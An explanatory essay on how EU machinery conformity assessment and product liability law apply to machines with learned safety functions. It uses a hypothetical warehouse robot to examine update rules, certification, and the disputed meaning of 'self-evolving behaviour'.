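# Conformity assessment and liability for machines whose behaviour is learned

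## How EU law approves machines and compensates the people they injure

Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a manufacturer, alone or with an outside body, shows that a product meets mandatory safety requirements before it goes on sale. Product liability law determines who pays when an unsafe product hurts someone. The European Union has common rules on both. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, sets the rules for machines before sale. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, sets the rules on compensation. As of early December 2026, both are about to apply. The directive covers products that reach the market from 9 December, and most of the regulation applies from 20 January 2027.

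Each text replaces an older one designed around machines whose behaviour an engineer had specified in advance. Many machines now act on models trained on data, and some of those models change after delivery. Such changes are hard to fit into either body of law, because both give great weight to the moment when a product is first supplied on the EU market ("placing on the market").

The rules are easier to follow with an example. A hypothetical mobile robot carries shelving around a warehouse where people also work. Its camera system, trained on images, detects people, and the robot stops when a person comes near. Stopping is a safety function because it carries out a protective measure and its failure could increase a risk.

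### Before sale: the CE system

The warehouse robot is legally machinery because it is an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system, joined together for a specific application. The Machinery Regulation's definition also covers a machine that lacks only the software for its application, so a manufacturer can't avoid the regulation by shipping the robot first and loading the software later. To be sold in the EU, the robot must meet the essential health and safety requirements, the mandatory design rules in Annex III of the regulation. According to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, an overview by EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety and health at work, most of the technical detail comes from European standards rather than the regulation itself.

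The manufacturer begins with a risk assessment. It first defines the limits of the machine, meaning its intended use and any foreseeable misuse, such as people riding on the robot. It then identifies the hazards and estimates each risk from how badly someone could be hurt and how likely the injury is. It decides which risks need reducing, reduces them, and repeats the steps. To reduce a risk, the manufacturer must first try to design the hazard out, perhaps by making the robot lighter and slower, then add protective measures such as the camera system, and use warnings to users only for the risk that remains. If the state of the art makes it impossible to fully meet the objective of a requirement, the manufacturer must come as close as possible.

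Harmonised standards make this manageable. These are European technical standards, and once one is cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that products following it meet the requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). If the standards bodies fail to produce a standard, the European Commission may, under certain conditions, issue "common specifications" with the same effect. European standards take six years on average, and in October 2026 the Commission proposed to cut this to four, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Four years is still long compared with the life of a camera model.

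The next step is the conformity assessment itself, and the amount of outside scrutiny depends on the type of machine:

- For machinery that appears on neither of the regulation's two special lists, the manufacturer checks its own design and production, and no outside body takes part.
- For one list, which includes circular saws and certain presses, the manufacturer may still do the checking alone, but only if it has followed harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the relevant requirements.
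- For the other list, of six categories, a notified body must always take part. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments.

Two of those six categories concern machine learning in safety functions. Both depend on the term "self-evolving behaviour", which the regulation does not define and whose scope is disputed.

If the assessment succeeds, the manufacturer draws up an EU declaration of conformity and so takes responsibility for the machine's compliance. It then affixes the CE marking, which is the manufacturer's own statement that the machine conforms and is not awarded by a public authority. If a notified body was involved in the assessment, its identification number follows the marking. Member states may not then keep the machine off their markets for reasons that the regulation covers.

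After sale, a manufacturer with reason to believe that its machine does not conform must correct, withdraw or recall it, and must alert the authorities if people are at risk. Anyone who makes a substantial modification, a change after sale large enough to make the product legally new, takes on the manufacturer's duties and must put the machine through conformity assessment again. Non-professionals who alter a machine for personal use are exempt. A change counts as substantial only if the original manufacturer neither foresaw nor planned it. Changes that result from learning may therefore not count, because the manufacturer of a machine built to learn planned for it to change.

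### After an injury: strict liability

Suppose the robot fails to stop and breaks a worker's leg. The CE system gives authorities grounds to act against the manufacturer, but it does not compensate the worker. Compensation comes from a separate body of law that dates from a 1985 directive. The European Commission describes the law's aim in *Liability for defective products* as a fair balance between the interests of consumers and producers.

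The central idea is strict liability, which means liability for harm without proof that the defendant was careless. According to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*, the injured person has to show only that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The robot's manufacturer can therefore owe the worker compensation even if it did everything a careful company would do.

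Under the new Product Liability Directive, the manufacturer is the first party liable for a defective product. If it is established outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU are also liable. If neither exists, the injured person can claim against the company that stores and dispatches the goods. A distributor becomes liable if no responsible company in the EU can be found and the distributor fails, within a month of being asked, to name one or its own supplier. A contract cannot take these rights away from the injured person.

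Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes; and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. The worker with the broken leg can claim, but the warehouse company cannot use the directive to recover the cost of its crushed racking. It would have to rely on its contract or on other national rules, which the directive does not affect. The worker has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation ordinarily expires ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

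Even under strict liability, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market, although this exemption has important exceptions for software. Where national law permits, it can also plead the development-risk defence, which is that scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

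The regulation applies directly in every member state, but the directive requires governments to pass national laws, so an injured worker in Spain sues under the Spanish law that implements it. Governments must bring these laws into force by 9 December 2026 and, with a few exceptions, may not make them stricter or more lenient than the directive.

### What "learned" means

In conventional control software, an engineer writes the rules. For example, if a laser scanner measures an obstacle closer than a set distance, the controller cuts power to the wheels. A reviewer can read that rule and test it with obstacles just inside and just outside that distance.

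Nobody has managed to write a comparable rule for recognising a person in a camera image, because people dress differently, bend, and stand partly hidden behind objects such as pallets. Engineers instead collect many images and mark the people in each one. A training procedure then adjusts a model's numerical settings, often millions of them, until its output matches the marks as closely as possible. The trained model can process images that were not in the training set. Its behaviour comes from the data and the training procedure, and an inspector who examines its settings will find numbers but no definition of a person.

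Evidence that such a model works therefore comes largely from trials. A model that detects 9,990 of the 10,000 people in a set of test images misses one in a thousand. That rate applies to a particular warehouse only to the extent that the warehouse resembles the test images.

A model can learn its behaviour in training and never change afterwards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It contains a list of codes for types of AI. Symbolic and expert systems, which typically work from rules or knowledge that people have written down, have a different code from machine learning. Within machine learning, systems that process images and video have one code and systems that learn from their environment have another. The list defines which systems a notified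 body may assess under the AI Act, so it does not settle what "self-evolving" means for machinery. The warehouse robot comes in three versions, and the important difference between them is when the model changes and who changes it.

Version A leaves the factory with a trained model that stays fixed. It fits the existing rules best, because the model the manufacturer assessed is still the one running five years later. But the assessment can miss a weakness that is present from the first day, such as a tendency not to detect crouching people, and it can remain unknown until a worker crouches in front of the robot. The same model may also detect fewer people if the warehouse installs new lamps. A court would then have to decide whether the robot was already defective when it reached the market, or whether its manufacturer should have allowed for different lamps.

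The manufacturer of Version B gathers images from robots in use, trains a new model every few months and sends it out as an update. A robot that hits someone in its second year is therefore running a model that did not exist on the day of sale. The update may be better on average but worse at something the old model did reliably, because retraining can disturb settings on which the earlier success depended. Test results for the old model are therefore weak evidence about the new one. If liability covered only defects present at the time of sale, a manufacturer would not be liable for a fault it introduced a year later. The new directive addresses this through the manufacturer's control, the period after sale in which the manufacturer supplies or authorises updates, connected services or modifications, or is able to supply updates.

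Version C keeps learning on the customer's site. Suppose the warehouse staff can mark a stop as unnecessary, and the robot uses those marks as training data. Staff in a hurry mark many stops. After some months the robot stops later than it did on delivery, while an initially identical robot in a quieter warehouse has hardly changed. Nobody released a new version, and the manufacturer may not hold a copy of either model. Before sale, the manufacturer could examine the learning procedure and the limits it had set on that procedure, but not the behaviour the robot would later learn. The Machinery Regulation extends the risk assessment to hazards from continued learning that are foreseeable at the time of sale. The Product Liability Directive makes the ability to go on learning relevant to whether a product is defective. Under either law, it is hard to say how much of one warehouse's influence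 on the robot the manufacturer should have foreseen.

### The dates

As of 5 December 2026, the last three dates in this table are still to come.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 June 2023 | The EU adopts the Machinery Regulation, which enters into force on 19 July 2023 |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force, with its obligations starting in stages |
| 23 October 2024 | The EU adopts the Product Liability Directive |
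| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation of 8 July 2026 enters into force and moves most AI rules for machinery out of the AI Act and into machinery law |
| 9 December 2026 | The new liability rules begin to cover products reaching the market |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies in general and replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 |
| 2 August 2028 | Deadline by which new AI requirements for machinery must apply |

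Older documents give slightly different dates. The directive originally covered products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", while the 1985 directive continued to cover only those placed on the market before that date, so neither covered products first sold on 9 December. A correction of 7 May 2026 closed the gap by changing the wording to "after 8 December 2026". For machinery, the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the 2023 law, gives a start date of 14 January 2027, which a correction later moved to 20 January.

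The amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems but did not change the start date of the Machinery Regulation. On 5 October 2026 Cyprus's labour inspectorate was still announcing a start in January 2027, though it gave the old date of the 14th, according to the Cyprus News Agency's *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα* (2026).

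Because the two new laws start to apply on different dates, the rules for the warehouse robot depend on when it reaches the market. A unit placed on the market on 8 December 2026 comes under the 1985 liability directive and the 2006 machinery rules. An identical unit placed on the market between 9 December 2026 and 19 January 2027 comes under the new liability directive but still the old machinery rules. From 20 January 2027, both new laws govern any robot newly placed on the market.

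## What the Machinery Regulation demands of a machine that learns

Most of Annex III of the Machinery Regulation concerns familiar hazards such as sharp edges, overheating and falling loads. A few clauses cover machines whose behaviour changes, and these determine how much the warehouse robot may learn once it is in use.

The clauses go back to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), which listed five concerns about new technology: robots working alongside people, machines connected to networks, software updates that alter a machine's behaviour after sale, machines that move without a driver, and whether manufacturers could fully assess the risks of machine learning before sale. In its impact assessment, the Commission preferred the option called "Burden minimisation and enhanced safety", which kept additions to the law to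 a minimum and left technical solutions to European standards, and explanations and examples to an official guide.

That division of labour explains why the clauses on learning are so short. It also leaves manufacturers with little to go on beyond the wording of those clauses, because the supporting documents are late. The Commission's expert group on machinery endorsed the first four chapters of the guide on 5 November 2026, according to *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an article by IBF Solutions, which sells CE-marking software. The group writing the guide had not yet fully approved the drafts on AI-based safety functions.

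### Foreseeing an "intended evolution"

Under Part B, point 1 of the annex, the risk assessment must cover hazards from later changes in the machine's behaviour, but only those foreseeable at the time of sale as an "intended evolution" of its self-evolving behaviour.

The preamble in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the compromise text that the Council sent to Parliament that January, extends the risk assessment to software updates foreseen at the time of sale. Version B of the robot receives retrained models from its manufacturer. If the manufacturer plans to retrain the camera model every few months, it must therefore consider before the first sale how retraining could weaken detection. Planned changes are not substantial modifications, so they do not require a second conformity assessment, but the manufacturer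 should already have examined them in the first.

The word "intended" is harder to apply to Version C, which keeps learning on site from stops that staff mark as unnecessary. The manufacturer might argue that late stops for people fall outside the clause because it intended only to reduce pointless stops, but this argument is weak because late stops are a hazard of the learning it intended. The risk assessment must also cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, including misuse resulting from "readily predictable human behaviour", and it is easy to predict that staff in a hurry will mark too many stops.

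### What the robot may not change

Section 1.2.1, on control systems, contains the main restriction on learning. The manufacturer must establish the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may modify settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, "including during the machinery or related product learning phase". This rule covers all control systems, so it applies to the robot whatever "self-evolving behaviour" turns out to mean.

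The word "could" in the rule means a manufacturer has to show that no change learning could produce in the robot would be dangerous. Showing that learning improves the robot on average isn't enough.

For a single number, such as the distance at which the robot begins to brake, this is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the robot travels at speed *v*, takes time *t* to react and brakes at a constant rate *a*, while a worker walks towards it at speed *w*. To stop before they meet, it must begin to react at a distance of at least

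*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *w*(*t* + *v*/*a*).

If the robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, and a worker walks at 1.6 metres per second, *d* is 2.97 metres. The manufacturer could set a minimum of, say, 3.5 metres in software that the learning procedure cannot alter, and let the robot learn any distance above it. The robot would then still react at 3.5 metres to anyone it detected, even if staff marked every stop as unnecessary for a year.

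The minimum does not protect a worker whom the camera system fails to detect. That worker's safety depends on how the manufacturer combines what the robot learns with what stays fixed. Suppose a fixed detector misses one person in a thousand, and the robot stops if either the fixed detector or a learning one finds a person. The pair fails only when both miss, so it cannot fail more often than the fixed detector alone, however badly the other one learns. If the learning detector can instead cancel a stop, the pair may miss anyone, including people the fixed detector finds. This is a problem for Version C, because the customer wants learning to reduce stops, and below the fixed minimum the robot can do that only by cancelling them.

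A rule on protective devices supports the same conclusion. The camera system is a protective device because it reduces a risk without being a physical barrier, and section 1.4.3 allows such devices to be adjusted only by "an intentional action". This rule suits a light curtain whose range a technician sets with a key. A worker who uses a touchscreen to dismiss a stop acts intentionally, but probably does not intend to adjust the robot's protection for everyone else in the building.

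On the most natural reading of these clauses, Version C's options are as follows.

| What Version C does on site | Position under Annex III |
|---|---|
| Learns shelf positions and quicker routes | Permitted inside the task and floor area that the manufacturer has defined |
| Learns to slow down earlier at busy corners | Permitted, provided that extra braking can't tip the load or create another hazard |
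| Learns a braking distance above a fixed minimum | Permitted if the manufacturer has shown that the minimum is safe |
| Learns to ignore detections that staff have dismissed | Barred if the robot could come to ignore a real person and nothing else would stop it |
| Collects images for the manufacturer to train on | Permitted; the robot changes only when the manufacturer sends an update, as with Version B |

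### Whether this amounts to a ban

In practice, the Machinery Regulation rules out unbounded learning in a safety function unless the machine has a further protective measure that does not learn. Without such a measure, the manufacturer can't show that no learned change could be hazardous, because a learning procedure that can reach any setting can reach one at which the robot drives into people.

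The regulation does not ban learning as such. Its reference to a "learning phase" would be pointless if machines could not have one, and Annex II lists safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. The Annex II entry is weaker evidence than it looks, because if "self-evolving" includes models that a manufacturer trains and then freezes, the entry may have been written only for those.

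Section 1.2.1 does not require manufacturers to predict what a model will learn. The manufacturer of Version C can leave the learned behaviour unpredicted if something fixed limits its effects, just as an engineer who fits a relief valve to a boiler needs to know the pressure at which the boiler bursts, but not everything that might raise the pressure. Manufacturers therefore cannot rely on the objection that nobody can foresee what a model will learn, even though it has some support from the Commission's doubts in 2021 about risk assessment and from the way copies of Version C come to behave differently in different warehouses.

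This reply is convincing for speed, position and distance, which the robot can measure without the learned model. It is less convincing for perception, because only another detector can check whether a shape in an image is a person. If the fixed detector can't tell a person from a pallet, the robot must stop for both, and the customer loses much of the benefit of learning. If it can tell them apart, the robot doesn't need the learned model for safety. The fixed detector's error rate is also known only for conditions like those of its tests. So the manufacturer can comply without foreseeing what the robot will learn, but it may have to sell a more cautious and less useful machine.

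No court or authority has ruled on this yet, because the regulation does not apply until January. The Commission must add further AI requirements to Annex III by 2028, and these could settle the question.

### The "state of the art" clause

Another provision of Section 1.2.1 is hard to reconcile with trained models: errors in the logic of a control system "shall not lead to hazardous situations". On a literal reading, a detector that misses one person in a thousand fails this requirement whenever nothing else protects the person it misses. Version A would fail too, even though its model never changes.

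Part B, point 3 softens the requirement when an objective cannot be met given the state of the art. The machine must then approach the objective "as far as possible".

The clause refers to the objectives of the requirements, so how much it helps a manufacturer depends on whether those objectives can be met. The objective here is that workers don't get hurt. If a laser scanner and a lower top speed would protect the people the camera misses, the objective can be met, and the manufacturer can't excuse itself by saying that all cameras make mistakes. But if a worker may be kneeling behind a pallet where a scanner can't reach, and a camera is the best means available, some misses are tolerable, provided that the manufacturer has done what else it can and warns users of the remaining risk.

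The clause would not excuse unbounded learning, even if the manufacturer argued that nobody knows how to guarantee the behaviour of a model that keeps learning. The manufacturer could freeze the model, and the robot would still be able to carry shelves.

The annex does not define "state of the art", and in practice officials look to harmonised standards. In April 2026, the Commission advised manufacturers facing an ambiguous rule on seat belts to follow the existing standards because they represented the current state of the art, according to the draft minutes in the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). Trained detectors have no comparable standard. A review of about 670 machinery standards was nearly complete at the time of the meeting, but participants worried that existing standards only partly covered the new requirements, especially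 those on AI. The robot's manufacturer would therefore have to argue from published research and competing products. Each unit must comply when it reaches the market, so as the state of the art advances, a detector that is good enough in a robot sold in 2027 may not be good enough in an identical one sold in 2030.

### Staying within the task, and correcting the robot

Three further duties in section 1.2.1 apply only to machines with self-evolving behaviour that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. These duties cover Version C and may also cover Version A, depending on the disputed meaning of "self-evolving behaviour".

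The control system must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". The space is easy to enforce. The manufacturer or installer draws a boundary on the robot's map, and a fixed program stops the robot from crossing it, even if the robot has learned a shortcut that would. The task is harder to define. Suppose the robot finds that it can clear an aisle by nudging fallen boxes aside. It has not left its floor area, and it is still delivering shelves, but nobody assessed it as a machine that pushes boxes. If the manufacturer defines the task as "transport", people can dispute whether that includes pushing boxes. A narrow list of permitted movements avoids this dispute.

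The second duty is to make it possible "at all times" to correct the machine to maintain its inherent safety. A trained model contains no written rule to fix, and retraining may introduce new faults. The dependable methods are to restore an earlier model or to switch the learned function off. Both need preparation, because the robot must keep a known good copy and still be able to work safely without whatever it has learned since. The regulation does not specify who must be able to make the correction, or whether a technician's visit is soon enough.

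Users can discover that a correction is needed by testing the safety functions, which section 1.1.2 requires machines to allow where applicable. The manufacturer must supply any special equipment for these tests. For the robot, staff might place a dummy in an aisle every week, sometimes standing and sometimes crouched. This would catch a large decline in Version C, but detecting a change from one miss in a thousand to two would take thousands of trials.

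The third duty concerns records of the robot's decisions.

### Records of decisions and software versions

The control system must allow the recording of data on the "safety related decision-making process" of software-based safety systems, and the data must be kept for one year after collection. All control systems must also keep a log of interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after sale, for five years after each upload. Both sets of records may be used only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so it is unclear how far an injured worker can use them in court.

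If Version B hits someone in March, the version log identifies the model it was running, and the decision data shows what that model detected. These records are less useful for Version C, because the robot changes its own model without anyone uploading anything. Section 1.1.9 requires the machine to collect evidence of modifications to its software or configuration. This probably includes changes the robot makes itself, but the section sets no retention period. Without a copy of the model from the day of the accident, an investigator could see that the robot failed to stop but could not rerun the decision. A careful manufacturer would have the robot save a dated copy each time learning changed its model.

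The regulation also leaves open what counts as data on a decision. A robot that processes ten images a second for 16 hours a day makes about 210 million decisions a year. Storing 200 bytes for each, enough for a timestamp and a short list of detected objects, takes about 42 gigabytes. Storing the images, at 100 kilobytes each, takes 21 terabytes. If the list shows that the robot detected nobody, only the images would show whether it had missed someone.

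### People near the robot

Under section 1.1.6, a machine with self-evolving behaviour must, where relevant, respond to people appropriately and communicate its planned actions comprehensibly to operators, including "what it is going to do and why". A robot might project its path onto the floor and show "waiting: person ahead" on a screen.

The required explanation of why the machine will act is modest. The section on ergonomics aims to reduce the discomfort, fatigue and stress of the people who work with the machine. A message that names the trigger for an action serves this purpose, but an account of the model's inner workings would not. The duty to communicate plans covers only operators, whom the annex defines as the people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. A picker who shares the aisle with a robot is an "exposed person". The robot must respond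 to her appropriately, but on the literal wording it need not communicate its plans or the reasons for them to her.

Section 1.3.7, on moving parts, gives her more protection. The manufacturer must adapt its measures against dangerous contact, and against psychological stress from interaction with the machine, to how people and machines share the space. The section distinguishes interaction from coexistence without direct collaboration, which is the warehouse robot's situation. This constrains learning in a way that the braking formula does not, because version C might learn to pass workers at a distance from which it could always stop in time and still frighten them. The annex gives no threshold for stress, so the manufacturer would have to choose a wider margin and justify it.

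### Supervision from a distance

The warehouse robot is also "autonomous mobile machinery", because in autonomous mode it performs its essential safety functions without permanent interaction from an operator. Depending on the risk assessment, Chapter 3 of the annex requires such a machine to work in an enclosed zone with protection around its edge, to carry devices that detect nearby people, domestic animals and other obstacles, or to do both. The robot shares its aisles with workers, so it relies on detection devices.

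Where relevant, the machine must also have a supervisory function that lets a person monitor it remotely without watching constantly. The supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and an alert when a dangerous or unforeseen situation requires intervention. The machine must be unable to operate when this function is not active.

The supervisor may only stop the robot, start it, or move it to a safe position and state, and only while she can see its working area directly or indirectly and its protective devices are operational. The control system must perform the safety functions by itself even when she gives an order, so she can't tell the robot to drive on past a person it has detected. She also can't teach the robot by marking a stop as unnecessary, so the manufacturer of Version C could not put a button for that on her console.

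Supervision is a poor safeguard against a weak detector. If the camera system fails to detect a crouching worker, an alert that depends on the same model will not go off. The supervisor would have to notice the worker on a video feed in time to act, perhaps while watching several robots.

### Protection against corruption, and the request for delay

Tampering can also make a robot dangerous. Section 1.1.9 therefore requires that connecting another device, directly or remotely, does not lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must identify the software and data that are critical for compliance and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must be able to show at all times which software it needs to operate safely, and it must collect evidence of any intervention in that software, whether legitimate or not. Section 1.2.1 adds that control systems must withstand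 reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties.

For Version C, the critical data arguably include the marks from which the robot learns. Someone could disable its protection by dismissing enough stops, without breaking into the software, and hurried staff might do the same by accident. The manufacturer could limit who may mark stops and how much any one person's marks count, but a fixed minimum is safer because it holds no matter who supplies the data.

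Manufacturers' associations have tried to have these duties postponed. CECIMO, the European machine-tool association, announced the campaign on 20 January 2026 in its *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026). The *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026) asked the Commission to delay section 1.1.9 and the five-year version log until 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, takes full effect. The signatories argued that manufacturers would otherwise have to complete two compliance exercises within a year, that harmonised standards would arrive too late, and that nobody had told them what authorities expected to find in the log.

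The complaint about the log is well founded, because the clause specifies so little. The cost figures are less persuasive. The signatories' members estimated a cost of more than €1 million for each platform architecture, the technical design shared by a group of products. About 90% of the itemised sum pays for six full-time employees over two years of revisions. Much of that work would presumably be necessary under the Cyber Resilience Act anyway, so the figure does not show how much a delay would save. The signatories put the cost of duplication at €5 million for some manufacturers, but they also described 70% of those costs as generic and unavoidable.

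The European Trade Union Confederation opposed an earlier industry request, arguing that companies had known about the security requirement for years while the law was under revision. It also warned against making conformity assessment depend on the completion of the guide, since nobody knew when it would be ready.

The European Commission told the expert group in April 2026 that it foresaw no delay and was giving priority to the standards, according to its minutes. When one manufacturers' representative suggested preparing a "Plan B", the Commission took note. On 3 November the head of a Spanish consultancy still gave 20 January 2027 as the start date, in Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta*. The signatories did not ask to postpone the limits on learning or the one-year decision records, so granting their request would not have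 changed either.

Some guidance on security has since appeared. One of the four guide chapters endorsed in November covers section 1.1.9 and two points of section 1.2.1, on resistance to outside influences and on the version log. The other three concern seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The Commission has confirmed that the guide is not binding, and IBF Solutions notes that the text may still change. The planned harmonised standard on corruption, EN 50742, was due for publication in October 2026, and the standards bodies hoped to have it cited before the regulation applies. According to IBF Solutions, the standard is meant to stop unauthorised interference from compromising a machine's control functions, especially its safety functions, and does not deal with IT security in general. Germany's statutory accident insurers have published their own test criteria, DGUV's *GS-IFA-M25*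 (2026), which cover only the regulation's minimum requirements on corruption.

The published chapter therefore gives the warehouse robot's manufacturer some guidance on recording a new camera model when it arrives. The manufacturer still has only the wording of section 1.2.1 as guidance on what the robot may learn by itself.

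## When an outside body must assess a learned safety function

Part A of Annex I lists six categories of product whose conformity assessment must always involve a notified body, and two of them concern machine learning. Certifiers, lawyers and industry representatives disagree about whether these two categories cover every trained model in a safety function or only models that keep learning after sale.

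### The two entries on machine learning

Point 5 of Part A in the European Union's Machinery Regulation covers safety components that use machine learning to ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The regulation defines a safety component as a part that reaches the market separately, so point 5 applies to a company that sells robot manufacturers cameras trained to detect people. Point 6 covers machinery with an embedded system of the same kind that has not been sold separately, so it would apply to a robot manufacturer that develops its own camera system.

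Point 6 applies "in respect only of those systems", so the notified body examines the camera system, while the manufacturer itself assesses the battery, wheels and lifting gear. A manufacturer that buys a camera already assessed by a notified body doesn't need a second assessment just because it builds the camera into a robot.

For the 19 categories in Part B of the annex, manufacturers do not need an outside assessment if they fully follow harmonised standards or common specifications. This exception does not apply to Part A.

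Part B includes "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons", and no harmonised standard yet covers every relevant property of a trained detector. A trained camera sold separately would therefore probably need a notified body even if it fell outside point 5. A camera system that the robot's manufacturer develops and builds in is not a separate product, and warehouse robots appear on neither list. If point 6 does not cover that system, no outside body has to assess it. The dispute over "self-evolving behaviour" therefore matters most to companies that develop their own detectors.

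### Why the entries are in Part A

Under Article 6, the Commission may add categories to Annex I, withdraw them, or move them between its two parts. It first assesses how serious a category's inherent risk is by combining the probability of harm with its severity. It considers, among other things, whether an injury would be reversible, how many people are exposed and for how long, and whether they could avoid the harm. For a safety component, it also considers how likely a failure is to have serious consequences. Its evidence includes past accidents and "close calls", defects found by market surveillance authorities, and at least four years of accident data, much of which the member states must supply.

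A category with a serious inherent risk belongs in Part A if at least one of four further conditions holds, and otherwise in Part B:

- Harmonised standards or common specifications covering the relevant requirements are lacking.
- Similar serious accidents keep happening because of risks that remain after the manufacturer's protective measures.
- Manufacturers repeatedly misapply the standards, and enforcement has not led to major improvements.
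- There is "a degree of uncertainty in the existing risk assessment methods" for new categories of machinery or technologies.

Parliament and the Council wrote points 5 and 6 into the regulation, but the Commission would apply these conditions if it wanted to move them. The two conditions based on experience are hard to satisfy for a technology with little accident history. The lack of standards is a good reason today, but only until standards exist. The last condition, in Article 6(7)(d), could keep learned safety functions in Part A for longer, because a published standard doesn't guarantee that anyone can estimate how often a trained detector will fail.

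### What the notified body examines

Article 25(2) gives the manufacturer a choice of three procedures. The best suited to a robot built in series is EU type-examination (module B) followed by production to the approved type (module C):

1. The manufacturer applies to one notified body of its choice and declares in writing that it has not made the same application to another. It supplies the technical documentation and access to a specimen robot.
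2. The notified body examines the documentation. For an autonomous robot whose safety depends on sensor data, this includes, where appropriate, a description of the system's capabilities and limitations and of the data, development, testing and validation processes behind it.
3. The body checks that the specimen matches the documentation and carries out tests. If the manufacturer has followed a harmonised standard, the body checks that it has applied the standard correctly. If not, the body must decide whether the manufacturer's own solution meets the essential requirements.
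4. The body records its work in an evaluation report. It then issues a certificate valid for up to five years, or refuses one and gives detailed reasons.
5. The manufacturer builds robots that match the certified type, on its own responsibility.

The documentation must describe the data, but the annex does not expressly require the manufacturer to hand over the training images. A notified body that wanted to know how many of the images showed crouching workers would have to ask the manufacturer. It could also request further specimens for its tests.

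Under full quality assurance (module H), the notified body approves the manufacturer's system for design, production and testing. The audit team must include someone with experience of the technology concerned. The team reviews the documentation for one model in each category and visits the manufacturer's premises. The body then carries out periodic audits, and may make unannounced visits and test products. Under unit verification (module G), a notified body tests each machine, which might suit a single custom-built installation but not a fleet of a thousand robots. The body chooses the tests itself if no standard or common specification exists.

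### What an update does to a certificate

The manufacturer must tell the notified body about every modification to the approved type that may affect compliance. Each such modification needs additional approval, issued as an addition to the certificate. Retraining a camera model counts as such a modification because it can weaken detection. If Version B falls under point 6 and its manufacturer retrains the model every three months, its certificate will need up to 20 additions over its five-year life. Annex VII requires the notified body to finish each review before the certificate expires but sets no shorter deadline.

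This duty concerns the type, meaning the design of the robots the manufacturer continues to sell. Whether it also covers robots already in warehouses is less clear, because a planned update does not require a new conformity assessment of a robot already sold. On a literal reading, a manufacturer might need approval to install the new model in the next robot it builds but not to send it to a thousand existing ones. A manufacturer that wanted all its robots to run the same model would have little reason to exploit this gap, but the gap could matter once the manufacturer stopped selling that type.

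Module H is more convenient when a model is retrained often. The manufacturer must report intended changes to its quality system, but a new model produced by an approved process does not necessarily count as such a change. The drawback is that the notified body may never examine most of the models that protect workers.

A certificate can also lose its validity even if the robot has not changed. The notified body must keep up with the state of the art and investigate if progress suggests that the approved type may no longer comply. If it withdraws the certificate, the manufacturer must stop placing that robot on the market. A manufacturer must apply to renew a certificate between twelve and six months before it expires. If neither the type nor the state of the art has changed, the body renews the certificate without new tests.

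### Does a frozen model have "self-evolving behaviour"?

"Self-evolving behaviour" can be read broadly to cover any trained model, since such a model's behaviour emerged from data during training, or narrowly to cover only a model that can keep changing after sale.

Two certification companies have taken the broad view. The Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* acknowledges that the term has no official definition and offers a working one: software that uses machine learning and operates on generalisations from data, whether trained before or during use. Intertek (2025) argues that the regulation concerns a system's capacity for learned behaviour rather than when it learns, and points out that the vast majority of deployed AI systems are fixed after training.

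Some industry advisers support the narrow view. *Die neue Maschinen-Verordnung EU 2023/1230* (Zoder, 2026), a presentation by a consultant to Austria's metal technology industry association, puts fully trained AI outside points 5 and 6. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) also lists systems that have finished training among those the provisions do not cover. Both the broad and narrow readings suit the interests of those who hold them, since certifiers would gain work from the broad one and manufacturers would save money under the narrow one.

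The narrow reading fits the words of the law better. A frozen detector does not change after training, so it does not evolve by itself. Points 5 and 6 also mention machine learning separately from self-evolving behaviour, which would be redundant if every trained model were self-evolving. *Control systems in the new regulation*, from the French technical publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur, also treats the two as distinct properties. Annex III uses the term "self-evolving" when it requires manufacturers to assess hazards from an "intended evolution" of behaviour during a machine's life, and a frozen model does not evolve during that time.

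The broad reading fits the stated reasons for the law better. Recital 54 in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) justifies outside assessment by citing the "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity" of self-evolving systems. A frozen neural network also depends on its training data and is just as opaque as one still learning. Occupational safety specialists Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues (2021) raised the same concern in *Sichere Maschinen* while the regulation was still a proposal, observing that designers of neural networks often cannot satisfactorily explain a system's behaviour even after the event.

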